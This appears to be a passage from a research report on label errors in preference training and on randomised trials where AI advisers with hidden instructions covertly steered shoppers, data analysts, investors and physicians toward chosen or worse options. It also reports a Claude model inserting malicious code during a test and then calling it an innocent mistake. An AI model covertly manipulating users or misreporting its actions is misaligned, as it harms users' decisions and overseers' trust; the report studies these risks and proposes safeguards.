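Better ways of asking could prevent some of these errors, and researchers have also tried to correct for them during training. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the same flip formula as above but let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. They train a second, simple model to predict the chance that each label has flipped, using the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the assistant being trained would score them. Training ignores the label if that chance is 50% and treats the other response as the preferred one if it is higher.

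In tests on UltraFeedback with a small language model, flipping 40% of the labels reduced ordinary DPO's accuracy to 51.9%, barely above chance, while the new method reached 70.8%. However, the researchers generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the method was meant to learn. To make the test more realistic, they limited the method to response lengths, but the flips still followed a regular pattern. Without added flips, which is closest to ordinary labelling, the method was more accurate than DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but its responses fared no better in comparisons (66.9% against 67.0%).

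The method needs assumptions about flips because flipped labels can't be distinguished from genuine disagreement using the labels alone. For example, 74% of labels would favour A if 74% of people preferred it and no labels had flipped, if 80% preferred it and 10% of labels had flipped, or if 90% preferred it and 20% had flipped. Xu and colleagues prove that their method would eventually learn the same preferences as it would from clean labels, but only if its estimates of the flip rates are accurate. Their proof that it can learn those rates assumes that it already predicts people's true preferences accurately.

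Methods designed to withstand noisy labels can make results worse if they assume the wrong kind of noise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested another such method, Dr. DPO, on flips that depended on response length. Once at least 20% of the labels had flipped, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO.

Luo and colleagues calculated how well any method could identify a flip from a single label. If a developer knew that 80% of people prefer A, and considered a particular label equally likely to have flipped or not, her best guess would be wrong 20% of the time, because one person in five sincerely prefers B. For a pair on which people split 55 to 45, she would be wrong 45% of the time. Labellers' errors are therefore hardest to find on close pairs, where labellers are also least consistent.

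Luo and colleagues' method gives less weight to labels that the partly trained assistant contradicts. When they used it to train a language model, it flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, and at least half of the labels it flagged were correct. Yet the resulting assistant beat one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels, averaging 54.1% across the three flip rates. A rival method averaged 54.0%, although its corrections were no more likely than random ones to fall on flipped labels. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. Much of their advantage must therefore come from something other than finding wrong labels, perhaps from making the assistant less dependent on any single label.

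Xu and colleagues also assume that the labeller formed a true preference before any error occurred. This would fit a fault that stored the opposite of her choice, since reversing the label would restore it. It doesn't fit the person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. If she had compared two greetings instead, reversing her label would bring it no closer to what she wanted, and a training method could do no better than ignore it.

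## Trials in which an assistant secretly favoured one option, 2025 to 2026

An assistant can covertly steer a user's choice without misstating what the user chose. Since 2025, several research teams have tested this in randomised trials with shoppers, data analysts, investors and physicians. Participants could read everything the assistant wrote, but not its instructions to favour a particular option.

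### An adviser that scored points for the worse choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people three decisions each and an AI adviser to discuss them with. Half the decisions-makers considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and the rest considered emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

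For each decision, participants read about an imaginary user's needs and saw four options, one of which suited that user best. The researchers gave each of the other three a flaw. Of the flawed products, one was suspiciously cheap and had few or no reviews, one exceeded the user's budget, and one looked cheap but tied the buyer to a subscription. The flawed ways of handling an emotional problem were avoiding it, venting without reflection and blaming oneself.

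Participants rated the four options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. Every adviser ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had the participant's scores from a short personality test. The researchers told the neutral adviser to serve the user's interests. They gave a second adviser a hidden aim, scored at 100 points if the participant ended up favouring one particular flawed option, 50 for either of the other flawed options and nothing for the best one. A third adviser had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics, such as charm, urgency and guilt trips.

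The journal *PNAS* published the final version of the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the two advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer a flawed option by roughly five to eight, a shift of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. In the preprint, participants who talked to these advisers also switched to the best option less often, in only about 5% of purchases and 12% of emotional problems, compared with 31.7% and 28.2% for those who talked to the neutral adviser.

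People who talked to the neutral adviser also sometimes switched to a flawed option, in 12.8% of the emotional problems and in either 28.3% or 35.8% of the purchases (the preprint gives both figures). Sabour and colleagues suggest that the model's own biases may have influenced these participants.

At the end, participants rated the adviser and described their impressions of it.

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
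|---|---|---|---|
| Called it helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called it helpful, emotional problems | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned a possible ulterior motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned a possible ulterior motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

For purchases, fewer people called the steering advisers helpful, so a company that tracked satisfaction would have seen a weak warning sign. For emotional problems, the adviser with only a hidden aim did as well as the neutral one. Giving an adviser a list of tactics did not reliably make steering more effective. It may have made shoppers more suspicious, but each group had fewer than 40 people, so the difference between 13.2% and 28.9% is about six people.

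Sabour and colleagues concluded from the helpfulness ratings that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. This evidence is indirect, because nobody asked participants whether the adviser had a hidden motive. Some may have suspected one without mentioning it, like the people who noticed a swapped photograph and kept quiet. Participants could also be right to call an adviser helpful if it was useful on most points and biased on one.

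The decisions were also hypothetical. Participants judged unbranded products for an imaginary person and had formed their first opinion of each product only minutes before the adviser began to change it.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Those participants had no special knowledge of fitness trackers. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested 50 people on work they do professionally: causal inference, the use of data to estimate what a programme or treatment causes. The trial challenges the common assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter.

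The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, examining data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to expand or end an advisory service for farms. The board considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity.

Each analyst therefore faced four decisions on which experts could reasonably differ:

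- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
- whether to compare how farms changed after joining, or to compare farms directly and adjust for their other differences
- whether to estimate the effect on the farms that had enrolled or on all members
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to larger producers

Each analyst then recommended what the board should do. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each of the four decisions and in the recommendation. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, the agent's instructions required it to remain honest, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

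On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have matched a coin flip 50% of the time if they had ignored the agent, so 86% is not itself the size of the effect. When the agent favoured option A, about 86% of analysts chose A. When it favoured option B, about 14% still chose A. The effect of the coin flip is the difference between the two:

0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points

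If no analyst deliberately chose the opposite of what the agent favoured, the coin determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice whatever the agent favoured. Half of those choices matched the coin by chance, so about 86% of all decisions matched it (72% + 14%).

Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With 50 participants, though, the researchers could have detected only large effects of these factors.

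The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its coin flip shifted the recommendation by 17 percentage points, but the result was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069). Each analyst made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical decisions, so a moderate effect was harder to detect. The analysts also had less freedom by then, because their own estimate was either above or below the board's threshold. The agent made them 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their estimate, but this result was even less certain (p = 0.110).

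However, the agent had already influenced the estimate. Each analytical decision could move it by several percentage points, enough to cross a threshold of 3 to 4%. From the agent's preferences in the four earlier decisions alone, the researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the service, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and involved few people, so the true figure may be lower. Still, it suggests that an agent could change an expert's conclusion without arguing for it directly.

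Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing a method once they know which one gives the best result. Late registration is not a serious concern for the 72-point effect, but it is another reason for caution about the 17-point effect.

The analysts had some reason to follow the agent. In IT之家's account, 6% of the analyses done with it had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes rather than 90. But the group without the agent consisted of 11 analysts who had chosen not to use it, according to another Chinese report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). They may have differed from the other 50 in skill or effort, so the comparison cannot establish how much the agent helped. If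 it did help, the analysts had good reason to trust its code, and some of that trust may have carried over to questions on which its judgement was no better than theirs.

### Funds and patients: choices with a right answer

In the analyst trial, both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) studied a choice in which one option was always worse. The experiment had 3,700 participants, including some who played banks or human advisers. About 300 investors used each version of the chatbot, and another 300 had no advice.

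Investors first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index and charged different fees. One took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%. Before any growth in the index, each payment was therefore worth:

| Payment | Fund charging 2 units and 9% | Fund charging 6 units and 3% |
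|---|---|---|
| 45 units | (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.13 | (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.83 |
| 100 units | (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18 | (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18 |

The fund with the lower charge per payment is better for payments of up to 66 units, and the other is better for payments of 67 or more. Both funds grow at the same rate, so neither the market nor an investor's attitude to risk affects which is better.

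The researchers instructed a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini to promote a randomly chosen fund. The same model had correctly identified the better fund 99% of the time when they asked it to, so it could usually have worked out when it was promoting the worse one.

| Source of advice | Correct choices when it promoted the better fund | Correct choices when it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
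| Chatbot from a bank that could profit | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person earning a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. A chatbot promoting the worse fund nearly halved that figure, to well below the 50% expected by chance. Telling investors that the bank might profit made almost no difference. Human advisers also influenced investors, but less than the chatbot did. Professional financial advisers had more influence than other people but, in an exploratory comparison, less than the chatbot.

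Investors received real money based on their fund's performance, but their choice of fund hardly affected the amount. For someone investing 45 units per period, choosing the worse fund cost about 4 pence on average. Investors may reasonably have decided that checking the chatbot's arithmetic was not worth the effort. They might be more careful when choosing a pension.

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) asked 225 physicians to make decisions about anonymised cases from neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct decisions and the other towards harmful ones. A panel of experts had agreed on which decisions were correct and which were harmful. Harmful decisions rose from 2% under the first set of instructions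 to 49% under the second, while correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians from the steering.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Hidden instructions had large effects in all of these trials but almost none in an experiment with 3,160 people, which Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reported in November 2026 in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation with the chatbot moved it by 21 points.

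One explanation is that people already had views about the policy. An investor comparing two invented funds has no past experience or loyalty that might make them resist the chatbot's argument, whereas someone with a political opinion may have years of experience and loyalty behind it. The results from Sabour and colleagues offer some support for this. People kept an initial preference for the best option in 29.9% of the emotional problems but only 12.6% of the purchases, perhaps because more people have dealt with a quarrel than have studied fitness trackers. But the best option may also have been easier to recognise in the emotional problems.

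Settled views cannot explain the whole difference, though, because one open conversation moved opinion on the same policy by 21 points, so how the chatbot delivered its arguments must also have mattered. The open conversation was an attempt to persuade, whereas the covert arguments appeared only when the policy came up. Users may have seen few of them, or paid them little attention while using the chatbot for something else.

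In this respect, the trials with large effects resemble the open conversation more than the eight weeks of covert argument. Participants consulted the assistant about a particular decision, and it argued for one answer before they decided. It made its arguments openly, although it hid its aim. If this explanation is right, the traveller is at much greater risk when she asks the assistant which hotel to book than when it praises hotel B in conversations about other things.

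There is also no sign that secrecy made the arguments more persuasive. In the index-fund experiment, investors who knew the bank might profit followed the chatbot's advice as readily as those who did not know. Secrecy may matter more to a company's reputation, or to whether users would consult such an assistant.

Time may matter too, because the analysts, investors and physicians made their decisions during or just after the conversation. Over eight weeks, people also read the news, talk to friends and forget what a chatbot told them. But some effects on political views do last. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a study of views on housing, immigration and economic policy, researchers instructed an AI to strengthen or weaken the views participants had stated. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but did not make anyone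 more confident. It might therefore be easier for an assistant to make a user doubt what she wants than to make her want something else.

The figures of 72 points and 1 point also measure different things. The analysts had to choose between two options, and many were probably close to indifferent, so a slight push could move nearly all of them from one option to the other. The same push might barely change how a person rates their agreement with a policy on a scale.

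Models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Some of the variation between studies may therefore reflect which model the researchers used.

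Advice that people admire does not always influence them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a real decision about a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, yet donations were the same in all three groups. This is consistent with the steering trials if the chatbot had no particular answer to promote, because it may have encouraged some people to give and discouraged others. But it does show that ratings of an adviser are a poor measure of its influence. Unlike Cheung's participants, many of those studied by Sabour and colleagues did change their preferences, without reporting any suspicion.

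### Missing a swap and missing a source of influence

None of these experiments demonstrated choice blindness, because nobody misstated what participants had chosen. An investor who picked the worse fund, for example, knew which fund she had picked.

The clearest evidence on this point comes from the analysts, whom Herdağdelen and colleagues questioned after the task. The analysts recalled most of their decisions correctly. When they justified those decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

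These explanations differed from the ones people gave for swapped photographs, which were invented and can't have influenced their choices. An analyst who says she measured yield per hectare because the agent's argument for it was sound may be giving her real reason rather than confabulating, even if she doesn't mention the agent. But her account leaves out where the reason came from, and that she would probably have heard an equally good case for the other measure if the coin had landed differently.

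The shoppers in the stockings study are a closer comparison, because they knew what they had chosen but overlooked an influence on it. The comparison is still imperfect, because the shoppers were influenced by a pair's position on a table, which is no reason to prefer it, whereas a sound argument is a good reason to prefer a method.

It is also unclear how many analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. A colleague who asks why an analyst used a certain method normally wants to know its merits, not who suggested it, so some analysts may have remembered that the argument came from the agent and thought this irrelevant. Others may have gone along with the agent because both options were reasonable and the choice wasn't worth arguing over. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. The analysts could read all of the agent's arguments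 and reject any of them, so it goes too far to call the result classic subliminal manipulation, as Alex Imas of Google DeepMind did, according to 新智元.

The ownership ratings are harder to explain away, though they concerned the recommendation and not the four decisions the agent influenced most. An analyst could reasonably regard a recommendation as hers if she had based it on her own estimate, and she may not have realised how much the agent had shaped that estimate. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence. He also warns that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgements its author barely considered.

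People can remember a final decision correctly but forget how they reached it. An analyst might remember choosing yield per hectare but forget that she first preferred the alternative. Sabour and colleagues could have tested for this because they recorded participants' ratings before the conversation. If participants had later misremembered those ratings as closer to their new ones, the result would have been more like what happens after an undetected swap. Jakesch and colleagues found a hint of this misremembering among people who wrote with an opinionated assistant.

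In other trials, researchers asked people more directly what they had noticed. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 49 reported something unusual about it, but only two physicians in the whole experiment suspected systematic steering. The others who noticed something odd may have put it down to the ordinary mistakes that AI models make, much as people who saw the wrong photograph thought they had pressed the wrong key.

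People can also notice that an assistant is pushing them and still follow it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a shopping assistant subtly promoted one of two products. Despite the title, only 39% of participants failed to notice. The steering still worked, and the researchers estimated that 36% of consumers would have switched products if the assistant had promoted the other one.

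Users need different information to detect a swapped choice than to detect a hidden influence on their choice. If an assistant tells a traveller who chose hotel A that she preferred hotel B, she can find the error by checking her own message. If it instead persuades her to choose hotel B because the assistant's operator earns a commission, the transcript shows only that she read the arguments, agreed and booked. To detect the influence, she would need to see the assistant's instructions or find out that it recommends hotel B to nearly everyone.

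The same is true of a developer who wants to learn from her choice. If a label records the wrong option after a swap, the developer could correct it by consulting the original choice, but a steered user's label already records what she chose. Her reasons may be sincere, and she might make the same choice again a week later, so checks for consistency or careless answers would not identify the problem. A model trained on the analysts' decisions as independent evidence of good statistical practice would mostly have learned the results of the coin flips.

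In ordinary use, the option an agent favours is not chosen at random, and the same model may favour the same option for everyone who consults it. Random leanings would make teams disagree, but the Anthropic researchers warn, according to IT之家, that many teams using one model could reach the same conclusion and mistake it for a consensus.

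## What helps people notice and correct an altered preference

To undo a swapped preference, a user has to notice the swap and then object to it. Researchers have tested a few ways of helping people do this, mostly with photographs of faces rather than conversations with an AI. They have also tested whether disclosing hidden influence helps people resist it.

### Warnings and guided recall

Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, tested warnings on 119 students who acted as eyewitnesses. The students watched four films of minor crimes and, after each, either picked the culprit from six photographs or said he was not among them. Two days later, they explained their decisions to an imaginary judge. For two of the four films, the researchers showed them someone they had not picked.

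One group read beforehand that procedural errors can occur when witnesses identify suspects. Two groups read a warning only after they had explained all their decisions, and a fourth group read none. The odds that the researchers report imply the following detection rates:

| Warning | Objected at once | Detected in total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swaps | 30% | 61% |
| After the swaps, general | 14% | 68% |
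| After the swaps, with an example of how a mix-up could happen | 14% | 50% |
| None | 19% | 65% |

Sagana and colleagues concluded that an early warning makes people object sooner but does not increase the total number of objections. The evidence for speed is mixed, because the early warning had a significant advantage over the two later warnings but not over no warning. However, the two groups that got a later warning had not yet read it when they saw the swapped faces, so they were in the same position as the group that got no warning. Together, these three groups objected to about 15% of the swaps, half the rate of the students with an early warning. An early warning probably has some benefit, though its size is uncertain.

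The totals are less informative because the final questionnaire told everyone that the researchers might have swapped some faces, which was a stronger hint than any of the warnings. Also, two of the four faces were wrong, so students who guessed would often have been right.

The early warning resembles the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. More specific instructions seem to work better, since people in Vogel's online experiment missed far fewer swaps when they were told to catch them. But an assistant would not need to warn people about its false statements if it knew which ones they were.

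Careful recall before seeing the swapped card helped more than a general warning. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the Lund card experiment with 30 students and the same photographs. After two of the three swaps, the experimenter handed over the wrong card at once and asked for reasons, as in Lund. After the other, the card stayed face down while an interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes guiding the student back through the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how she knew she had decided, but never asked why she preferred the face or suggested anything about it. The student saw the card only after this interview.

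| | With the interview | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Objected on seeing the card | 8 of 25 (32%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Reported the swap later | 12 of 25 (48%) | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| Never detected it | 5 of 25 (20%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |

The difference is large for such a small experiment, but the interview may not explain all of it. The interviewer knew which cards were wrong, and no students had an equally long conversation about something else, so students may have inferred from the extra attention to one choice that it mattered. Even after the interview, only a third of the students objected when they saw the card.

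Timing probably mattered. When the Lund researchers encouraged people to talk at length after a swap, they detected about as many swaps as usual. In the Swedish policy experiments, people who explained a false answer they had accepted may even have moved further towards it. To check its understanding, an assistant should therefore ask the traveller what she wanted before showing her its own version, rather than ask her afterwards what appealed to her about hotel B.

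Giving people an easy way to object does not ensure that they will. In the first experiment by Marchant and colleagues, participants explained each choice by clicking one of seven buttons, including one that read "I chose the other card". They clicked it on only about a fifth of the trials in which the cards had been swapped. They also clicked it on 2 to 3% of trials without a swap, perhaps because they had selected the wrong card.

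### Disclosing who wants what

In the index-fund experiment, a chatbot promoting the worse fund was just as effective when investors knew that a bank might profit from their choice. But Greubel and colleagues did not tell investors which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so investors could not know which recommendation to distrust. The margin of error was about eight percentage points in either direction, so the disclosure could still have had a modest effect.

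*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two experiments in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot promoted them, 61.2% did. Telling people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelling those books "Sponsored", lowered the share only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

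The researchers also let participants exchange their book for a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. About a third kept their book the first time. When a chatbot had promoted the sponsored books, that share fell by about five percentage points on the second offer, whether or not people had seen the labels. Most people therefore stood by their choice, but because the only alternative was a dollar, the experiment does not show how many would have picked another book.

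Disclosure worked better in an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but participants saw different information about it.

| What participants saw | Average movement towards the chatbot's side (0–100 scale) |
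|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no difference because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Yet Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to give this kind of information since 2 August 2026. The fuller disclosure revealed which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue and that it had instructions to hide its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not determine which of these details mattered.

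It is unclear why this disclosure worked when the sponsorship labels did not, since both revealed what the chatbot was promoting. Shoppers may have thought a sponsored book could still be good, whereas an instruction to conceal a goal suggests bad faith. Even with the disclosure, half of the persuasive effect remained. The researchers also picked policies on which people were relatively easy to persuade. They warn that the disclosure's effect might fade as people get used to such notices, and that a company could misstate its purpose unless the law made disclosures binding and open to audit.

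### Four proposals for assistants

The following measures are proposals whose support comes from related experiments. No published experiment appears to have tested them against swapped preferences in a live conversation.

An assistant could keep the user's exact words and show them beside any restatement. Before it searched for rooms, the traveller would see her own message about hotel A next to the assistant's summary, so she could compare the two instead of relying on memory. The software should copy her message directly, because a model that summarised it wrongly might also misquote it. Showing both texts would remove a condition that made swaps easy to miss in Wu's experiment, where labellers saw the wrong response without the one they had chosen. It would not ensure that people object, since the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues could compare the AI's paragraph with their own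 and still usually preferred the AI's.

An assistant could also ask for the user's position before it gives advice. The guided interviews suggest that recalling a choice makes a later swap easier to catch. However, stating a position does not prevent persuasion, since everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had rated the policy before the chatbot changed their minds. The main benefit is a record of the user's original position. At the end of the conversation, the assistant could point out that the traveller first preferred hotel A and now prefers hotel B, and she could consider whether she had heard a good reason to switch.

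Asking users what they prefer before advising them has drawbacks. A user with no settled preference may form one because of the question and then feel bound by it. An assistant with access to her answer may also simply agree with it. A developer could avoid this second problem by hiding her answer from the assistant until it has given its advice.

If an assistant gave the best case for both sides, users would see arguments that a biased adviser would leave out. The analysts whom the agent steered toward a method chosen by coin flip heard its case for only that method. If they had heard both cases, they would have had to decide for themselves. But an assistant with a hidden aim could deliberately make one case weak. Using two separate copies of the model, each instructed to argue for one option, would make this harder. Balance is also the wrong goal when one option is clearly worse. An investor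 comparing two funds with different fees needs the correct calculation, and a persuasive case for the worse fund could only mislead her.

An assistant that acts for a user could ask for confirmation before it books or buys anything. This would probably have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard in Anthropic's marketplace, because the owner would have recognised it. Confirmation would help less if the user had already accepted a swap. The prompt "Book hotel B?" repeats the false premise that she chose hotel B, and participants in the experiment by Marchant and colleagues seldom used a similar button for objecting. Asking her to choose again between the two hotels might not help either, because people who miss a swap often come to prefer the option they had rejected. The confirmation should therefore include her original request and point out any conflict with it, such as a booking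 in the centre for someone who asked for quiet.

The assistant's wording might also matter, since people who notice a swap often blame themselves. Saying "I may have misunderstood you" would put the blame on the assistant, which could make it easier for a user to speak up.

### Estimating how reliable labels are

Developers can save each choice behind a preference label, with the full text of both responses, at the moment the labeller clicks. If a software fault later reverses the label, they can correct it from the saved record. To find out whether the labeller would make the same choice again, they need to repeat the comparison.

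Suppose labellers judge 1,000 pairs twice, a few days apart, and choose a different response the second time for 180 of them. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The simplest assumption is that every label has the same chance, e, of being a slip, and that slips are independent. Two labels for a pair then differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

share of pairs with different labels = 2 × e × (1 − e)

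A slip rate of 10% gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which matches the 180 pairs. Because of sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8.5% to 11.5%. With only 100 pairs, the range would be about 5.5% to 15%.

The same result could also arise if labellers have no preference on 36% of the pairs and choose at random, while their choices on the rest never change. Two random choices on the same pair differ half the time, which again gives 18%. Distinguishing the two explanations would require at least four rounds of judgements.

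| | Slips on 10% of all labels | Random choices on 36% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two judgements differ | 18% | 18% |
| Three judgements are not all the same | 27% | 27% |
| Four judgements split two against two | 4.9% | 13.5% |

The distinction matters because a majority vote over repeated judgements corrects most slips, but it can't recover a preference that labellers never had.

Reversing the order of the responses in the second round can also show whether labellers favour one side of the screen. A labeller who then changes her answer has picked the same side twice. Suppose 130 of the 180 changed answers came from picking the left side twice and 50 from picking the right side twice. Random slips should split about evenly, so the surplus of 80 suggests that labellers favour the left, much as the shoppers in the stockings study favoured the right. The 10% estimate for random slips would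 then be too high, because it includes the effect of position.

Labellers who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are. Consistency also doesn't prove that their judgments are good, because a labeller who always prefers the longer response will pass all of these checks.

### Confidence, ties and reference sets

Developers could ask labellers how sure they are and give less weight to the labels they are unsure of. Grassi and colleagues found that confident people objected to more swaps, but initial confidence did not predict which of the student witnesses would detect one. *People confabulate with high confidence* cautions that people can be very sure of themselves even when their decision rests on weak internal evidence.

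A second confidence rating may be more useful than the first. After the student witnesses saw a wrong face, their average confidence fell from 69% to 44%, even though they had objected to fewer than one in five wrong faces. After a correct face, it fell only from 71% to 66%. A developer could show labellers some of their recorded choices and ask how sure they are now. A sharp fall would be a reason to check the record, even if nobody had complained.

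A "no preference" option would spare labellers from inventing an answer. Researchers usually record it as half a vote for each response, which trains the reward model to score the two equally. That makes sense if the labeller thinks the responses are equally good, but not if she can't judge them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues therefore treated "can't tell" as a separate answer and excluded those answers. Labellers in a hurry could use either option to avoid difficult comparisons.

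A clean reference set is a collection of pairs whose labels several careful people have checked. Developers can mix these pairs into ordinary work to see how often labellers get them wrong, or use them to test for altered labels. McNemar's test, for example, compares two reward models on the same pairs and counts only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If both models learned from equally good labels, these pairs should split about evenly. A split of 600 to 400 would suggest that one model learned from worse labels.

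Wu found that this test reliably detected corruption once 20% of labels had been flipped, although overall accuracy had fallen only slightly. A test that compared several trained models detected it at 10%. Each test requires either data known to be clean or the budget to train several reward models, which developers often lack. For questions of taste, a "clean" label may mean only that the people who checked it agreed.

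### Changing the question

Wu also proposes changing how developers collect preferences, for example by having labellers state their criteria before they choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether such changes affect the answers. Their participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. A route lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. People can judge a route by the points it collects or by the quality of its decisions. Those who judge by decisions may prefer a route that heads for the destination to one that stops to pick up a coin. A training method that assumes people judge by points will infer the wrong preferences from people who judge by decisions.

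The researchers tried to get people to judge paths in whichever of two ways the training method assumed. Showing the relevant score beside each path worked for both ways, in groups of about 40 people, and so did teaching people to calculate the score, in groups of ten. Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved nine people significantly towards judging by points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference.

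The objection is that this changes the answer instead of measuring it more accurately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express what they value, not what they value. They could partly check this in the game because they had told participants what everything was worth. In most cases, a system trained on the new answers played better by those values. But one result supports the objection. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third way of judging. The question did not significantly move people towards that way of judging, and instead moved them towards judging by the quality of decisions.

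There is no known correct score for an answer to a personal question. If rewording the question put to labellers made their scores more consistent, a developer could not tell whether the new wording had helped them express an existing preference or had created a new one. Comparing several wordings would at least show which labels depend on how the question is worded.

### What the rules prohibit and what someone would have to prove

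Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

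Companies also publish rules for their own models. According to Semafor, Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its model should behave, says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". A deliberate preference swap would break that rule, but an honest misunderstanding would not. One-sided advice is harder to classify, since even the agent that steered the analysts had instructions to remain honest. A model may also break a written rule. Semafor reports that during a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, a Claude model tried to get malicious code into a software project and then told people it was an innocent mistake.

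Proving a breach of Article 5 would be difficult if the user reports no harm. A traveller who enjoyed her stay at hotel B and never noticed the swap does not know she has anything to complain about. Her original message could prove that the assistant misstated her choice, but not that she would otherwise have booked hotel A. Steering is even harder to prove in a single case, because nobody can tell which of the analysts' decisions the coin flip determined, even though it determined most of them.

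The harm may also be too small to count as significant. Choosing the worse index fund cost a typical investor a few pence in the experiment, and a hotel that pays commission may be only slightly noisier than one that doesn't. A company could impose such losses on millions of people without seriously harming any one of them. An auditor with access to the assistant could randomly assign users to versions with and without the suspect instructions and compare their choices. That would establish whether the instructions change what people choose, even if no user complained, but a regulator would still have to show that the harm was significant.
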